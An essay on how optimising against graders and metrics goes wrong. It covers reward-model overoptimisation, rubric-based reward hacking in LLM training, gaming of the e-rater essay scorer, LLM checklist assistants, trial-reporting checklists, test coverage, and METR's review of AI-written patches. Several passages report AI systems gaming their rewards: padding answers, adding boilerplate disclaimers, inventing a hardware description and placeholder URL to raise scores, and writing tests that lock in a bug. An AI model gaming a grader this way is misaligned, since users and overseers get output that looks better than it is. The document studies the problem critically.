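Gao, Schulman and Hilton measured the effect of training against a grader in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). Human judgments at every stage would have been expensive, so they used a large reward model as a stand-in for people and called its score "gold". They trained smaller proxy reward models on its choices, then optimised a chatbot against a proxy. The proxy score kept rising, while the gold score rose at first and then fell.

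The simplest version of the experiment needs no reinforcement learning. The chatbot writes n answers and the proxy picks the one it scores highest. Gao and colleagues measured how far this selection moves the output from the chatbot's normal answers, using a distance d, where d² = ln n − (n − 1)/n. The gold score roughly follows

R(d) = d(α − βd),

where α is the initial rate of improvement and β reflects how quickly the proxy's errors eat into it. With illustrative values of α = 1 and β = 0.25, the gold score peaks at 1.0 when d is 2, which means picking the best of about 150 answers. Picking the best of 22,000 gives a gold score of 0.75, no better than picking the best of six.

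Larger proxies and more training data gave better results. But the gold standard was a model too, so the experiment shows one model's score diverging from another's. A proxy's score could diverge from people's judgments sooner or later than that.

### Training on a written rubric

Developers increasingly use written rubrics instead of reward models, because it is hard to tell which qualities a reward model has learned to score highly. A rubric lists what a good answer to a particular question should include. An LLM judge decides whether the answer meets each criterion, and the reward is the weighted share of criteria met. Anyone can read the criteria, which should make it harder for a polished answer with little substance to earn a reward.

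In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) tested this with a small open-weight model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, on medical and science questions. They trained it with a weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, and separately with a stronger one, GPT-OSS-120B. A panel of three leading models (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) graded the answers with the same rubrics but had no influence on the training.

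With the weak judge, the training score rose sharply while the panel's score levelled off. Every 25 steps, the researchers calculated what share of the criteria newly marked as met by the judge had been rejected by all three panel members. On medical questions, this share rose from 39% to 65%. With the stronger judge, it stayed between 15% and 21%. Both judges made similar mistakes, such as accepting a recommendation without the reason that the criterion also required.

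The medical model trained with the weaker judge also did worse on HealthBench, a separate set of medical questions with rubrics written by physicians. Its score rose from 0.214 to 0.293 after 200 steps, then fell to 0.277 by step 450. It lost about a fifth of its gain, although the paper gives the figure as a quarter. The 2022 experiment showed a similar but larger peak and fall. The model trained with the stronger judge levelled off at about 0.32.

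A better judge could not make up for what the rubrics left out. The panel compared the untrained model's medical answers with those of the model trained with the stronger judge. With the rubrics in front of them, the panel members preferred the trained model on 86% of questions. Without the rubrics, they preferred the untrained model on 78%. Their ratings without rubrics, on a scale from 1 to 7, show why:

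| Quality | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 |

The average answer grew from 2,086 to 5,778 characters. The rubrics encouraged longer answers, because 90.2% of their weight was on criteria that an answer meets by containing something, and only 8.6% was on avoiding errors or unwanted content. During training, the share of "contain" criteria the model met rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, while the share of "avoid" criteria it met fell from 51.6% to 49.6%. The model improved most on criteria for safety disclaimers, from 25.6% to 60.4%. A model can meet many of these criteria by ending every answer with advice to see a doctor.

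Some of the added text was informative, though. About half of the rubric weight was for specific statements, for example that plasma volume increases more than red cell mass in pregnancy. The share of these that the model included rose from 21.1% to 33.7%.

Longer answers may also explain most of the fall in factual correctness. The panel's rating scale is based on the number of errors, so an answer with one or two incorrect claims gets a 5 and one with five or more gets a 1. Answers that met more "contain" criteria tended to have more incorrect claims (a correlation of 0.20), but the proportion of their claims that were incorrect barely changed (−0.01). The model may have made more errors only because it made more claims, but a patient would still have more wrong statements to act on.

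### Changing how the criteria add up

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) attributes much of the problem to adding up a separate score for each criterion, which lets a model miss the criterion that matters and make up the points on the others.

Suppose a rubric for a question about a feverish baby has ten equally weighted criteria, six about deciding how urgent the case is and four about general care. One answer meets all six urgency criteria but says nothing about general care, so it scores 0.6. Another meets every criterion except the one for telling the parents to go to hospital now, and scores 0.9.

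The study's remedy, ProRubric, groups related criteria and gives credit for a group only if the answer meets every criterion in it. The first answer still scores 0.6, but the second now scores 0.4 because it earns credit only for general care. An answer also loses a group's credit if it triggers that group's failure clause, for example by delaying urgent care.

The problem appears even before training. The researchers edited an untrained model's answers to 300 clinical questions and measured the change in the ordinary summed reward. Naming an extra item without discussing it raised the reward by 7.3 points. Deleting the key recommendation lowered it by only 0.9 points, about as much as a harmless paraphrase changed it.

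They then trained Qwen3-4B with different versions of the reward. Coverage is the score on rubrics like the ones used in training. Appropriateness is the score on separate criteria from physicians, such as whether the answer states an emergency referral clearly. DeepSeek-V4-Pro graded both.

| Version | Appropriateness | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 54.1 | 26.6 |
| Criteria summed | 26.0 | 32.1 |
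| Summed, with half the length limit | 27.1 | 30.4 |
| Summed, with different weights | 25.3 | 32.0 |
| Same criteria, grouped | 34.9 | 33.8 |
| Same criteria, one overall score | 36.7 | 34.9 |
| ProRubric | 36.8 | 35.0 |

Summing the criteria raised coverage by more than five points but cut appropriateness by more than half. Grouping the same criteria without rewording them recovered about a third of the lost appropriateness, and using a single overall score recovered slightly more.

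Shortening the answers hardly helped. The summed reward had made them about four times as long as the untrained model's, so cutting them by 42% still left them more than twice as long. The experiment doesn't show what would happen at the original length. But ProRubric's answers were longer than the shortened ones and scored almost ten points higher for appropriateness, so length can't be the whole explanation.

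None of the modified rewards restored appropriateness to its starting level. ProRubric still adds up scores across its groups, so extra material can still earn extra points. The untrained model scored high partly because its cautious answers leave out much of the content that the rubrics reward. However, a simpler method also beat ProRubric on appropriateness, with about the same HealthBench coverage. Training the model to imitate a set of example answers, with no reward, raised appropriateness to 66.3. It also lowered the model's score on MedQA, a test of medical exam questions, from 65.2% to 59.5%, while ProRubric stayed at 65.1%.

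Grouping helped much less in science, where the criteria tend to require derivations and a model cannot meet them just by naming a topic. In writing, appropriateness rose by 16 points even when the criteria were summed. Two LLM judges without rubrics also preferred the trained model's writing in nearly every comparison, so training on a rubric does not always make answers worse.

Those two judges disagreed about science. GPT-5.6-luna preferred the untrained model in 90% of pairs, and DeepSeek-V4-Pro preferred it in 1%. An LLM's overall preference is therefore an unreliable standard of quality, even when no rubric skews it. This is somewhat less of a concern for the results of Mahmoud and colleagues, because all three of their judges leaned the same way.

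### Better judges, earlier stopping and other fixes

In the experiments by Mahmoud and colleagues, the stronger judge more than halved the loss of overall quality, from 2.26 to 0.95 points in medicine and from 1.65 to 0.31 in science. But it costs much more to run, and even the best of the trained models beat its untrained version in only 37.6% of comparisons made without a rubric.

Stopping training earlier uses fewer resources, but developers need to know when to stop. They couldn't tell from the weak judge's score, which was still rising at or near the end of training. Mahmoud and colleagues found a warning sign that needs no second judge. They had the model write answers with the rubric in view, then measured how much less likely the model would be to write the same answers without it. This gap narrowed as the model learned to meet the rubric without seeing it. With the weak judge, the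 gap stopped narrowing within 100 steps of the peak in the panel's score. Stopping there would still leave the rubric without the missing penalties.

*Rubric Dropout* (2026) randomly omits some criteria at each training step, so that the model never trains on the same rubric twice. *RubricArmor* (2026) repairs faulty rubrics before training starts. Either method can be combined with a better judge. Random omission seems unlikely to help when nearly all the criteria reward adding text, because the remaining ones will reward it too.

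Requiring an answer to meet every criterion at once can also weaken training. When ProRubric merged all the criteria into a single group, every answer received the same reward in about two thirds of the sets that the model wrote for comparison. The model learns from differences in reward between answers to the same question, so it learned nothing from those sets.

### AI reviewers trained for a high score

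Some developers train AI reviewers in the same way. REMOR's developers rewarded it for criticism, relevance and suggestions. Wu and colleagues also list ReviewRL, which looks up related work and is rewarded for the quality of its reviews and for consistent ratings. REM-CTX is rewarded when its comments correspond to the paper's figures and to outside scholarly information.

Taechoyotin and Acuna (2025), who developed REMOR, report that its reviews earned more than twice the average reward of human reviews. Because REMOR was trained to increase this reward, the result shows that the training worked, but not that the reviews were twice as good. A reviewer can earn credit for criticism by noticing the extra weekly lesson in the homework study, but it may also earn credit by asking for a larger sample and one more experiment, requests that would suit almost any paper.

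Independent evidence on REMOR mainly concerns its metrics. Three of them withstood rewording with one LLM judge but failed with another. This is a reason to doubt the reward, but not evidence that the trained reviewer exploits it. A direct test would give the model the same planted errors before and after reinforcement learning. If it wrote more criticisms and suggestions but found no more of the errors, the training would have improved only the form of its reviews. Experts would also need to check a sample of the new criticisms, since planted errors cover only some of what a good reviewer notices.

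CycleResearcher uses an AI reviewer's scores to train a model that writes papers. The reviewer was trained to imitate human scores, which connects the reward to human judgment. But if the reviewer also learned to favor polish, the writing model would learn to produce it. This risk is greater than in the laundering experiments, where a model rewrote a paper at most ten times, because training can repeat the cycle far more often and affects every paper the model writes afterwards.

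Optimising against a reviewer can also lead to substantive changes. *AI for Auto-Research* (Kong, Sun and colleagues, 2026) describes a system called ARIS that raised a draft's score from 5.0 to 7.5 overnight through repeated review and revision. ARIS ran more than 20 experiments and removed claims that the evidence did not support, so some of the gain may well be deserved.

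## Machine grading of student essays

Testing companies were building software to match human marks decades before anyone trained a chatbot against a grader. Ellis Page, who developed the first automated essay scorer in the 1960s, distinguished what he wanted to measure from what a computer could count. *The BABEL Generator and E-Rater* (Perelman, 2020) quotes his example of diction. A computer could not judge whether a student had chosen apt words, but it could count the words that were not on a list of common ones, and students with better diction probably use more of these less common words. Page called this kind of proxy a "prox".

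The best-studied modern essay-scoring program is e-rater, which the Educational Testing Service (ETS) has used since 1999. ETS runs the GRE, an American exam for admission to graduate school, and TOEFL, a test of English as a foreign language.

### From features to a mark

Attali and Burstein (2006), in *Automated Essay Scoring With e-rater® V.2*, list the ten features that the second version of e-rater measures:

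- Four are error rates, for grammar, usage, mechanics (such as punctuation and typing errors) and style.
- Organisation compares the essay with a standard plan of an introduction, three supported main points and a conclusion.
- Development is the average length of those parts.
- Two features measure how rare and how long the words are.
- Two compare the essay's vocabulary with that of earlier essays on the same topic at each mark from 1 to 6.

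The program puts the features on a common scale, takes a weighted average, and rescales the result so that its marks have the same mean and spread as a human marker's. The weights can come from a regression on essays people have already marked, or from experts' judgment. In the regressions, organisation and development generally had the largest weights, while the two topic-vocabulary features together had 15% of the weight. None of the ten features measures whether a claim is true or follows from the one before.

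Suppose organisation and development together carry half the weight, and the rescaling doubles the weighted average and adds 3.5. An essay one standard deviation above average on both features, and average on the rest, scores 3.5 + 2 × 0.5 = 4.5, one point more than an average essay. A student could earn that extra point by writing five full paragraphs, even if they were nonsense.

Attali and Burstein tried to keep the features fairly independent of length, but length still influences them somewhat. E-rater adds 1 to the number of errors before dividing by the number of words. A 500-word essay with no grammar errors therefore gets a lower adjusted error rate (1 in 500) than a 100-word essay with none (1 in 100). Perelman describes the organisation feature more simply, as the number of parts the software finds. Multiplying that number by the parts' average length gives the length of the essay,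 so a formula that rewards both also rewards length.

### What agreement with human markers proves

*The Research Foundation for the GRE® revised General Test* (Wendler and Bridgeman, 2014) collects ETS's studies of the exam. On essays giving an opinion about an issue, e-rater's marks correlated more closely with a human marker's (0.79) than two human markers' did with each other (0.74). On essays assessing someone else's argument, the correlation between two human markers was slightly higher (0.79) than between e-rater and a human (0.76).

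Attali and Burstein themselves warn against relying on these figures. They point out that a scorer that only counted words would agree with human markers almost as well as the markers agree with each other, yet would clearly not be valid. Among students writing in good faith in a timed exam, the better writers usually write more, so a high correlation can't show whether the scorer is responding to length or quality. It is also weak evidence of how the scorer would grade an essay written to suit its formula.

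Comparisons with students' other writing are more informative. In a study of about 1,700 prospective graduate students, e-rater's marks correlated at 0.24 with marks for two pieces of the students' coursework, compared with 0.31 for one human marker and 0.38 for two. For grades in courses with a lot of writing, the figures were 0.27, 0.29 and 0.34. So e-rater's marks reflected something about writing ability beyond the exam, though less than human marks did. Correlating essay length alone with the same coursework marks and grades would show how much of this a word count could explain.

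### Experts try to fool e-rater

For *Stumping E-Rater* (Powers, Burstein and colleagues, 2001), ETS asked writing experts and others to write essays that its marking software, e-rater, would score higher or lower than they deserved. According to Wendler and Bridgeman's summary of the design, the 27 writers included students, linguistics professors and ETS's own assessment specialists. They received a description of how e-rater worked, including the cue words it looked for. They then wrote 63 essays on four GRE topics and explained why they expected each to mislead the software. Two trained readers, who knew the study's general aim but not what each writer had intended, also marked every essay from 1 to 6.

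Writers who tried to get an undeserved high mark from e-rater succeeded with 26 of 30 essays (87%), while those who tried for an undeserved low mark succeeded with 10 of 24 (42%). The 87% slightly overstates the first group's success, because it counts six essays that e-rater scored only half a point above the readers' average, a gap that can arise when the two readers differ by a point. But e-rater's score was at least one point too high on 20 of the 30 essays, and at least three points too high on three.

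The most successful trick was to repeat the same paragraphs several times. Rewording the first sentence of each copy and swapping a few words also worked. Other writers rambled or used faulty logic, but included relevant vocabulary and complex sentences. NCTE's *Machine Scoring Fails the Test*, a 2013 statement by an American association of English teachers, notes that the essays scored too low included some with subtle transitions and frequent literary allusions.

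E-rater agreed with human readers much less often on these essays. Its score was within a point of the human mark about 65% of the time, compared with 93% in the study of prospective students. The two readers were still within a point of each other 92% of the time. The correlation between the readers' scores was 0.82, but e-rater's correlations with them were only 0.42 and 0.37.

ETS then added filters that send repetitive essays to human markers. The study had also used experts with inside information, so supporters of automated scoring could reply that ordinary students would not get the same results.

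### BABEL and its marks

Les Perelman, a retired director of writing programmes at MIT, answered that objection in 2014 by building the BABEL generator with three undergraduates over four weekly meetings. The program turns one to three keywords into an essay of grammatical gibberish, with no understanding of what it writes. One essay includes the question, "Why is imaginativeness so pulverous to happenstance?"

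Computer-generated essays got high marks from all four scoring systems that the team testing them could use. Curmudgucation (2014), an education blog, reports that an essay generated from the word "privacy" scored 5.4 out of 6 on a classroom product called MY Access!, with strong marks for "focus and meaning".

The fullest record concerns e-rater, which marks essays on ETS's practice site for the GRE. Perelman paid to submit essays to the site, and *BABEL Generator* lists the marks and word counts for 38 of them. Sixteen got a 6, eighteen got a 5 and four got a 4. The feedback on top-scoring essays included the comment that the writer "articulates a clear and insightful position on the issue".

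Every essay was equally meaningless, so the list also works as a test of length:

| Words | Essays | Marked 4 | Marked 5 | Marked 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 600 | 5 | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| 600–895 | 5 | 0 | 5 | 0 |
| 896–998 | 28 | 0 | 12 | 16 |

Perelman made the longer essays by generating two texts from the same keywords and shuffling their paragraphs together. Doubling the amount of nonsense therefore raised the score by a point or two. Human graders also favoured padded peer reviews, but by about half a point on a seven-point scale. The only other issue essay in Perelman's experiment, at 1,071 words, did not receive a normal mark and carried a warning that it was too long to score accurately.

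Perelman acknowledges that students can't run BABEL in an exam hall, but he claims they can learn the same tricks by memorising rare words and inflating their sentences. The evidence that rare words alone raise marks is weaker. In a 2014 ETS experiment, researchers replaced up to 5% of the words in GRE essays with longer, rarer synonyms, and 80–90% of the marks did not change. Perelman fairly objects that 5% of a 200-word essay is only ten words. The experiment still suggests that a few fancy synonyms won't get a weak essay a top mark, but it didn't test extra length.

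FairTest's *Testing Computerized Writing Exams (expanded)* reports that an American schoolboy filled the opening paragraph of an eight-paragraph essay with repetitions of "I just wanted to see if this computer program worked." An automated scorer built by ETS gave the essay the highest mark. The account may be biased, since FairTest campaigns against the misuse of tests and the boy's mother was a leading critic of testing in Virginia, but the experiment is easy to repeat.

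### A human marker as a safeguard

ETS's main defence is that e-rater does not mark important exams alone. The GRE has used it alongside a human marker since 2008. The practice site that gave BABEL's essays sixes used e-rater alone, so Perelman's results don't show what a BABEL essay would score in the real exam.

The strength of the safeguard depends on how ETS combines the human and e-rater marks, which it has described in two ways. According to Wendler and Bridgeman, ETS used e-rater only to check the human mark. If the two marks agreed, the human one stood, and if they didn't, a second person read the essay, so the final mark came entirely from people. But according to a 2020 ETS web page quoted by Perelman, the final mark is the average of the two when they closely agree.

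Either rule would stop a BABEL essay, because a person would give it a 1 and e-rater a 5, and the gap would bring in a second reader. The rules produce different results for a competent but padded essay. Suppose a person gives it a 4 and e-rater a 5. With e-rater as a check, a second person decides. If a one-point gap counts as close agreement under the averaging rule, the student gets 4.5, which includes half a point for padding.

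ETS researchers found that e-rater marked essays by candidates from mainland China more than half a standard deviation higher than human markers did, a gap they didn't find for Taiwan. They suggested that coaching schools might be teaching students to memorise long passages. Such passages are grammatical and well structured, but a human marker may notice that they don't quite fit the question. Wendler and Bridgeman say that ETS chose the checking rule because averaging human and e-rater marks could introduce serious bias.

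A human marker may also mistake a memorised passage for the student's own work when seeing it for the first time. Perelman cites a case from Brooklyn College where readers noticed coaching only because a whole batch of essays used "however", "accordingly" and "therefore" in the same order.

Some authorities have been reluctant to let software mark essays. Australia planned to have software score the writing tasks in its national school tests by 2020, but postponed the plan indefinitely after criticism from Perelman and others.

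### The BABEL detector

ETS also built a detector for BABEL essays, described in *Developing an e-rater Advisory to Detect Babel-generated Essays* (Cahill, Chodorow and Flor, 2018). The researchers generated more than 100,000 BABEL essays on 100 exam topics, and the 2014 version of e-rater gave most of them a 4 or 5. They then collected essays by real candidates with similar e-rater marks and trained a classifier to tell the two groups apart. The classifier made no mistakes on 41,260 essays not used in training.

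They next ran it on 434,656 essays from real exams, to see whether it would wrongly flag honest students' work. It flagged 90, according to the breakdown by task. The 76 given in the abstract is the number for only one of the five tasks. Human markers had given all but one of the flagged essays either the lowest mark or no valid mark. ETS would send a flagged essay to a human marker, so a false alarm would do a student very little harm in an exam.

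The classifier that detects BABEL essays uses the same features as e-rater. BABEL essays contained so many rare words that their vocabulary scores did not overlap with those of real students. E-rater's formula gives higher marks for more rare words, even far beyond the range where rare words are associated with good writing. This is an example of extremal Goodhart, and the classifier works by flagging essays that fall outside the normal range.

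Cahill and colleagues acknowledge that text with only some nonsense mixed in would be harder to identify. The classifier would probably not flag an essay by a student who pads every paragraph and uses a memorised list of twenty impressive words, and e-rater would still reward the padding. A commentary published by NEPC, an education policy centre, criticises ETS for trying to catch its critics instead of improving the scoring.

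That criticism is a bit harsh, because the newer version of e-rater had gained features for grammar and coherence, and it gave many BABEL essays lower marks. But it did not lower their marks on the task that asks candidates to compare two sources, where Perelman points out that nearly all the BABEL essays still got a 5.

As a more general remedy, Cahill and colleagues also measured how closely related the words in an essay are, using numerical representations learned from news articles. On opinion essays by learners of English, real candidates' essays averaged 0.132 and BABEL's averaged 0.093, with hardly any overlap. On the task with two sources, real candidates' essays averaged only 0.103, and the two groups overlapped considerably. This measure comes closer to meaning than word length does, but it still can't detect a false claim, because an essay which says that vaccines cause the diseases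 they prevent is also full of closely related words.

### Essays written and graded by language models

LLMs can produce essays that stay on topic and use ordinary vocabulary, so a detector for BABEL's strange words is unlikely to catch them. *AI-generated Essays* (2024) finds that e-rater has limitations with essays that AI has written or heavily influenced, and recommends new weights and features that capture deeper thinking. It also reports that a detector trained on one model's essays can often recognise another model's with high accuracy. Such a detector helps an examiner establish who wrote an essay, but doesn't address students who have learned, without AI, to write fluent paragraphs that say very little.

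Writing clean prose took skill in the ETS exams, where candidates had no spelling or grammar checker, but it no longer does when students can use an LLM at home.

Classroom products still use simple safeguards. According to *Types of Flagged Essays in the Portfolio* (2026), MY Access! does not score an essay with fewer than 50 words or three punctuated sentences, but a padded essay easily passes that check.

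An LLM can also grade essays, and it would probably recognise BABEL's sentences as nonsense, though that is an easy test. LLM judges gave reviews higher marks for comprehensiveness after another model had merely reworded them, and they may well treat essays the same way. The size of the effect could differ, since a school essay is simpler than a review of a research paper.

Tests that reword an essay without changing its meaning, pad it or plant errors in it would work on essay graders with little change. Whether a planted factual error should lower the mark depends on the exam. A history teacher would want to take marks off for a wrong date, but the GRE mainly tests reasoning and writing, so the same error may matter less there.

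Agreement with human marks could hide an automated grader's failure to penalise factual errors. NCTE says some human markers are told not to judge whether an essay's information is accurate. An LLM trained to reproduce those marks would learn to ignore factual errors too, which would raise its agreement with the markers.

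## Checklists and test coverage as measures of completeness

E-rater gives credit for an introduction, three main points and a conclusion, even if they are nonsense. Research checklists and test coverage also measure whether every expected part is present, but there are better reasons for choosing those parts. Conferences ask for error bars because readers need to know how uncertain a result is, and programmers track which lines their tests run because a test can't find a bug in a line it never runs. Still, a paper can be unsound even if it has every item on the checklist, and a program can have bugs even if its tests run every line.

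### The NeurIPS checklist assistant

NeurIPS authors attach a checklist of 15 questions to their papers, such as whether the paper discusses its limitations, reports error bars and describes the computers used. They answer "yes", "no" or "not applicable" and justify each answer. In 2024, authors could try an LLM assistant that checked these answers before they submitted the paper. Goldberg, Ullah and colleagues (2024), in *Usefulness of LLMs as an Author Checklist Assistant for Scientific Papers*, describe the trial. (Goldberg also led the experiment with padded reviews.)

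The assistant, based on GPT-4, handled each question separately. It received the question and its guidelines, the author's answer and justification, and the text of the paper. It then returned comments and a score of 0, 0.5 or 1. The researchers showed both 0 and 0.5 to authors as "needs improvement". Reviewers never saw the results.

All 234 submissions had between 8 and 13 answers marked "needs improvement", and more than half had at least 12. Warnings this common do little to show authors where their paper is weak. The comments were more specific, but they usually made four to six points per question, or 60 to 90 per paper.

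Of the 63 authors who completed surveys before and after using the assistant, 70% found it useful and 70% planned to change something. Their expectations had been higher. Among 52 responses describing problems, 20 mentioned inaccuracy and 14 mentioned excessive strictness. In one case, the assistant treated a thought experiment as a real one and requested details of the set-up.

Many of the planned changes concerned the checklist rather than the research. Of 35 responses that described specific changes, 14 mentioned fuller justifications and only six mentioned more detail about experiments, data or computing. Authors submitted 40 papers twice and changed at least one justification in 39 of them. More than half of the changed justifications at least doubled in length. This comparison covers only the checklists, though Goldberg and colleagues call the revisions substantive. A longer justification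 may direct readers to the right section of the paper, or it may add no useful information.

The researchers then tested what would happen if a conference used the assistant to check papers automatically. They had GPT-4o rewrite the justifications in response to the assistant's feedback, without changing the papers. GPT-4o had three attempts, and the researchers kept the highest-scoring justification for each question. The assistant then scored these justifications again, so lucky scores in the first round can't explain the gains.

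Scores rose on 14 of the 15 questions. Some of the new justifications may have deserved higher scores, because a clear explanation of where to find the error bars is better than a bare "yes". But GPT-4o also invented a description of the hardware and a placeholder web address for the code, and the assistant gave both full marks. It could not open web links, but it had the paper's text and could have detected that the hardware description was missing.

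### Complete reports of flawed trials

Medical researchers have used reporting checklists for much longer. The best known is CONSORT, the Consolidated Standards of Reporting Trials, first published in 1996. It is meant to improve the reporting of randomised trials (Turner, Shamseer and colleagues, 2012, *Does use of the CONSORT Statement impact the completeness of reporting*).

A trial can be reported completely and still have a high risk of bias, meaning that its design or conduct is likely to distort its result. Suppose a paper states that a nurse gave the new drug to every second patient who arrived. This describes the allocation completely, but the method is poor because the nurse knows when the new drug comes next and can keep the sickest patients from getting it. Another trial may use a properly concealed random list but leave it out of the report.

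Papers can often omit methods that a trial used. *Bad reporting does not mean bad methods for randomised trials* (Soares, Daniels and colleagues, 2004) compared papers on 56 cancer trials with the trials' original protocols. All the trials had adequately concealed the allocation, but only 42% of the papers reported it, so anyone judging the trials by their papers alone would have underrated many of them.

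Incomplete reports can also hide real faults. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Characteristics and research waste of immunotherapy randomized clinical trials*, assessed both reporting and risk of bias in 74 published trials. They considered a report adequate if it included at least 75% of the key CONSORT items. They counted 37 published trials as research waste because of inadequate reporting or a design flaw. Since 37 trials had a design flaw, every inadequately reported trial must have had one too, which gives this breakdown:

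| Reporting | At least one design flaw | No design flaw |
|---|---|---|
| Adequate | 25 | 37 |
| Inadequate | 12 | 0 |

All the inadequately reported trials had a flaw, compared with 40% of the adequately reported ones. Complete reporting was therefore informative, but it did not guarantee a trial without flaws. The difference is partly automatic, because the researchers counted an "unclear" risk of bias as a flaw. A trial with a good method could count as flawed because its report did not describe the method.

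The 75% threshold also allowed some important omissions. About 26 papers did not explain how the researchers generated the random sequence. Only 12 papers failed the threshold, so at least 14 or so passed without this explanation. As with the summed rubrics used to train chatbots, authors could make up for missing a crucial item by reporting less important ones. *Randomized Controlled Trials on Intracerebral Hemorrhage* similarly argues that items on randomisation matter more than items on scientific background.

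Studies in other fields also link fuller reporting with a lower risk of bias. In *Quality of reporting and risk of bias*, a review of occupational health trials, papers on low-risk trials reported an average of 61% of the CONSORT items on randomisation, compared with 28% for high-risk trials and 21% for trials of "some concern". The last figure is probably the lowest because assessors choose that category when a paper gives too little information. In *A Critical Appraisal of Reporting in Randomized Controlled Trials Investigating Osteopathic Manipulative Treatment*, adherence to CONSORT was 24.5 percentage points lower in trials with a higher risk of bias from randomisation.

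The relationship doesn't hold for every trial. In *Reporting quality and risk of bias of randomized controlled trials of Chinese herbal medicine for multiple sclerosis*, the trial with the least complete report did not have the highest risk of bias.

Complete reporting is still valuable because it lets readers find faults. If a checklist required the homework app study to describe what each group of pupils received, the paper would have to mention the extra weekly lesson. That sentence would satisfy the checklist and also reveal that the comparison was unfair. A ticked box is therefore weak evidence that a study is sound, but the information reported to earn it may be what a reader needs to find a fault. AI reviewers, too, can catch a planted error only if the paper contains enough detail to expose it.

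Asking authors to disclose limitations only works if reviewers don't penalise them for being honest. The NeurIPS guidelines note that authors may fear admitting limitations, and state that reviewers will be told not to penalise them for it. Without that protection, authors have a reason to fill the limitations section with remarks too general to count against them.

### Full test coverage and a surviving bug

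Programmers test software by running parts of it and checking the results. Test coverage is the share of the code that a set of tests, called a test suite, runs. Statement coverage is the share of statements that the tests run, and branch coverage is the share of possible outcomes of the program's decisions that the tests reach.

Suppose a shop charges 5 for delivery but delivers orders of 50 or more for free:

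```python
def delivery_fee(total):
    fee = 5
    if total > 50:
        fee = 0
    return fee
```

One test checks that an order of 80 has free delivery, and another checks that an order of 20 costs 5 to deliver. Both pass, and together they run every line and take both branches of the `if`, so statement and branch coverage are 100%. But a customer who spends exactly 50 still pays for delivery, because the programmer wrote `>` instead of `>=`.

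A test suite can reach 100% coverage by running the function on 80 and 20 without checking either result. *Revisiting Deep Neural Network Test Coverage from the Test Effectiveness Perspective* (2020) cites a study by Zhang and Mesbah in which the number of checks correlated strongly with a suite's ability to find faults.

Mutation testing measures whether tests detect changes in the program. A tool makes copies of the program, called mutants, each with one small change, and runs the tests on every copy. If a test fails, the suite has "killed" that mutant. The mutation score is the share of mutants killed, ideally leaving out any that behave exactly like the original.

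The tool could make three mutants of the delivery function. If it changes the fee from 5 to 6, the test with an order of 20 fails. If it changes the 0 to 1, the test with an order of 80 fails. But if it changes `>` to `>=`, both tests still pass, which shows that neither tries an order of exactly 50. This surviving mutant is the correct program. The suite with no checks would kill none of the three mutants, despite its full coverage.

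### What coverage predicts

*Coverage Is Not Strongly Correlated with Test Suite Effectiveness* (Inozemtseva and Holmes, 2014) tested whether suites with higher coverage kill more mutants. The study randomly drew subsets of the developers' own tests from five large Java programs. It used 1,000 subsets of each size (3, 10, 30, 100 or more tests), for a total of 31,000 suites.

When the researchers ignored suite size, coverage and the share of mutants killed had rank correlations of 0.79 to 0.95, where 1 means the two measures rank all the suites in the same order. But larger suites tend to cover more code and kill more mutants. Among suites of the same size, the correlation was always lower. For Joda Time, a library for handling dates, it fell from about 0.85 to almost zero. For Apache POI, which handles Microsoft documents, it fell from 0.94 to between 0.46 and 0.85, depending on the size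 of the suite and the type of coverage.

They also calculated the share of mutants each suite killed, counting only mutants in code that the suite ran. Among suites of the same size, this share generally had a low correlation with coverage. Coverage is therefore a much better measure of how much of the program the tests reach than of how carefully they check it.

Despite these results, a team that writes more tests to raise its coverage will probably find more bugs. Comparing suites of equal size leaves out that benefit. However, nobody had written these tests to hit a coverage target. A developer under pressure to reach 90% could write tests that run code without checking it, and those could do worse than a random subset of the tests studied. Inozemtseva and Holmes sensibly recommend using coverage to find poorly tested code but not as a target.

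Mutants are artificial, so a high mutation score is useful only if it goes with finding real bugs. In *Are mutants a valid substitute for real faults in software testing?*, Just, Jalali and colleagues (2014) studied 357 real faults and found that mutant detection correlated significantly with real fault detection, independently of coverage. Other evidence is more favourable to coverage. *On the Effectiveness of Snapshot Testing* (2026) cites an analysis by Kochhar and colleagues in which coverage correlated moderately with test effectiveness in one large system and strongly in another.

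### Tests written by language models

LLMs now write many tests. In *Do Coverage and Mutation Scores of LLM-Generated Test Suites Correlate with Their Effectiveness?*, Zhao, Zhou and Cohen (2026) had 11 LLMs write more than 100,000 tests for 318 Java methods. Each method had a version with a real bug and a corrected version. Some models ran both with and without extended reasoning, for a total of 13 configurations.

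When the models saw the corrected code, configurations with higher branch coverage wrote tests that caught more of the real bugs, with a correlation of 0.86, and the correlation for mutation score was the same. These figures are uncertain because there were only 13 data points, but they suggest that both measures can help a developer choose a model. Both were much less useful for comparing test suites written by the same model, where the correlation between coverage and bugs caught was typically below 0.2.

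In every comparison where the models saw the buggy code, test coverage correlated only weakly with finding the bug. One reason is that an LLM can mistake the bug for the intended behaviour. In one example, a method should have treated two text objects containing "abc" as equal even though they were of different types. The buggy version returned false, and the LLM wrote a test that required that result.

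The same could happen with the delivery function. An LLM that sees only the code might add a test that requires an order of exactly 50 to cost 5. This test would kill the last of the three mutants and raise the mutation score to 100%, but it would fail as soon as somebody fixed the bug. Mutation testing measures how closely tests constrain what a program does, not whether the program should do it.

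### AI-written patches that pass the tests

Tests written by people can also miss reasons to reject a program. For its *Research Update* (2025), METR, an organisation that measures AI capabilities, had Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempt 18 tasks from two large open-source projects. The model's patches, or proposed changes to a program, passed the tests written by the projects' developers in 38% of attempts. METR's staff reviewed 15 of these patches by hand and found none that a project could accept without further work.

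Only four of those 15 patches had passed the tests. One of the four still had a fault in its main function, which the tests should have caught. All four lacked adequate tests of their own, and three had inadequate documentation. The reviewers estimated that patches that passed would take 26 minutes to fix on average, compared with the 1.3 hours the original developers needed for a typical task. So the AI had done useful work, but the patches that passed were less finished than their test results suggested.

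In a larger follow-up, METR (2026) used actual maintainers, the people who decide which changes a project accepts. Four maintainers from three projects reviewed 296 patches by five models, without knowing whether a person or an AI had written each one. The tasks came from SWE-bench Verified, a popular coding benchmark that scores patches with automated tests.

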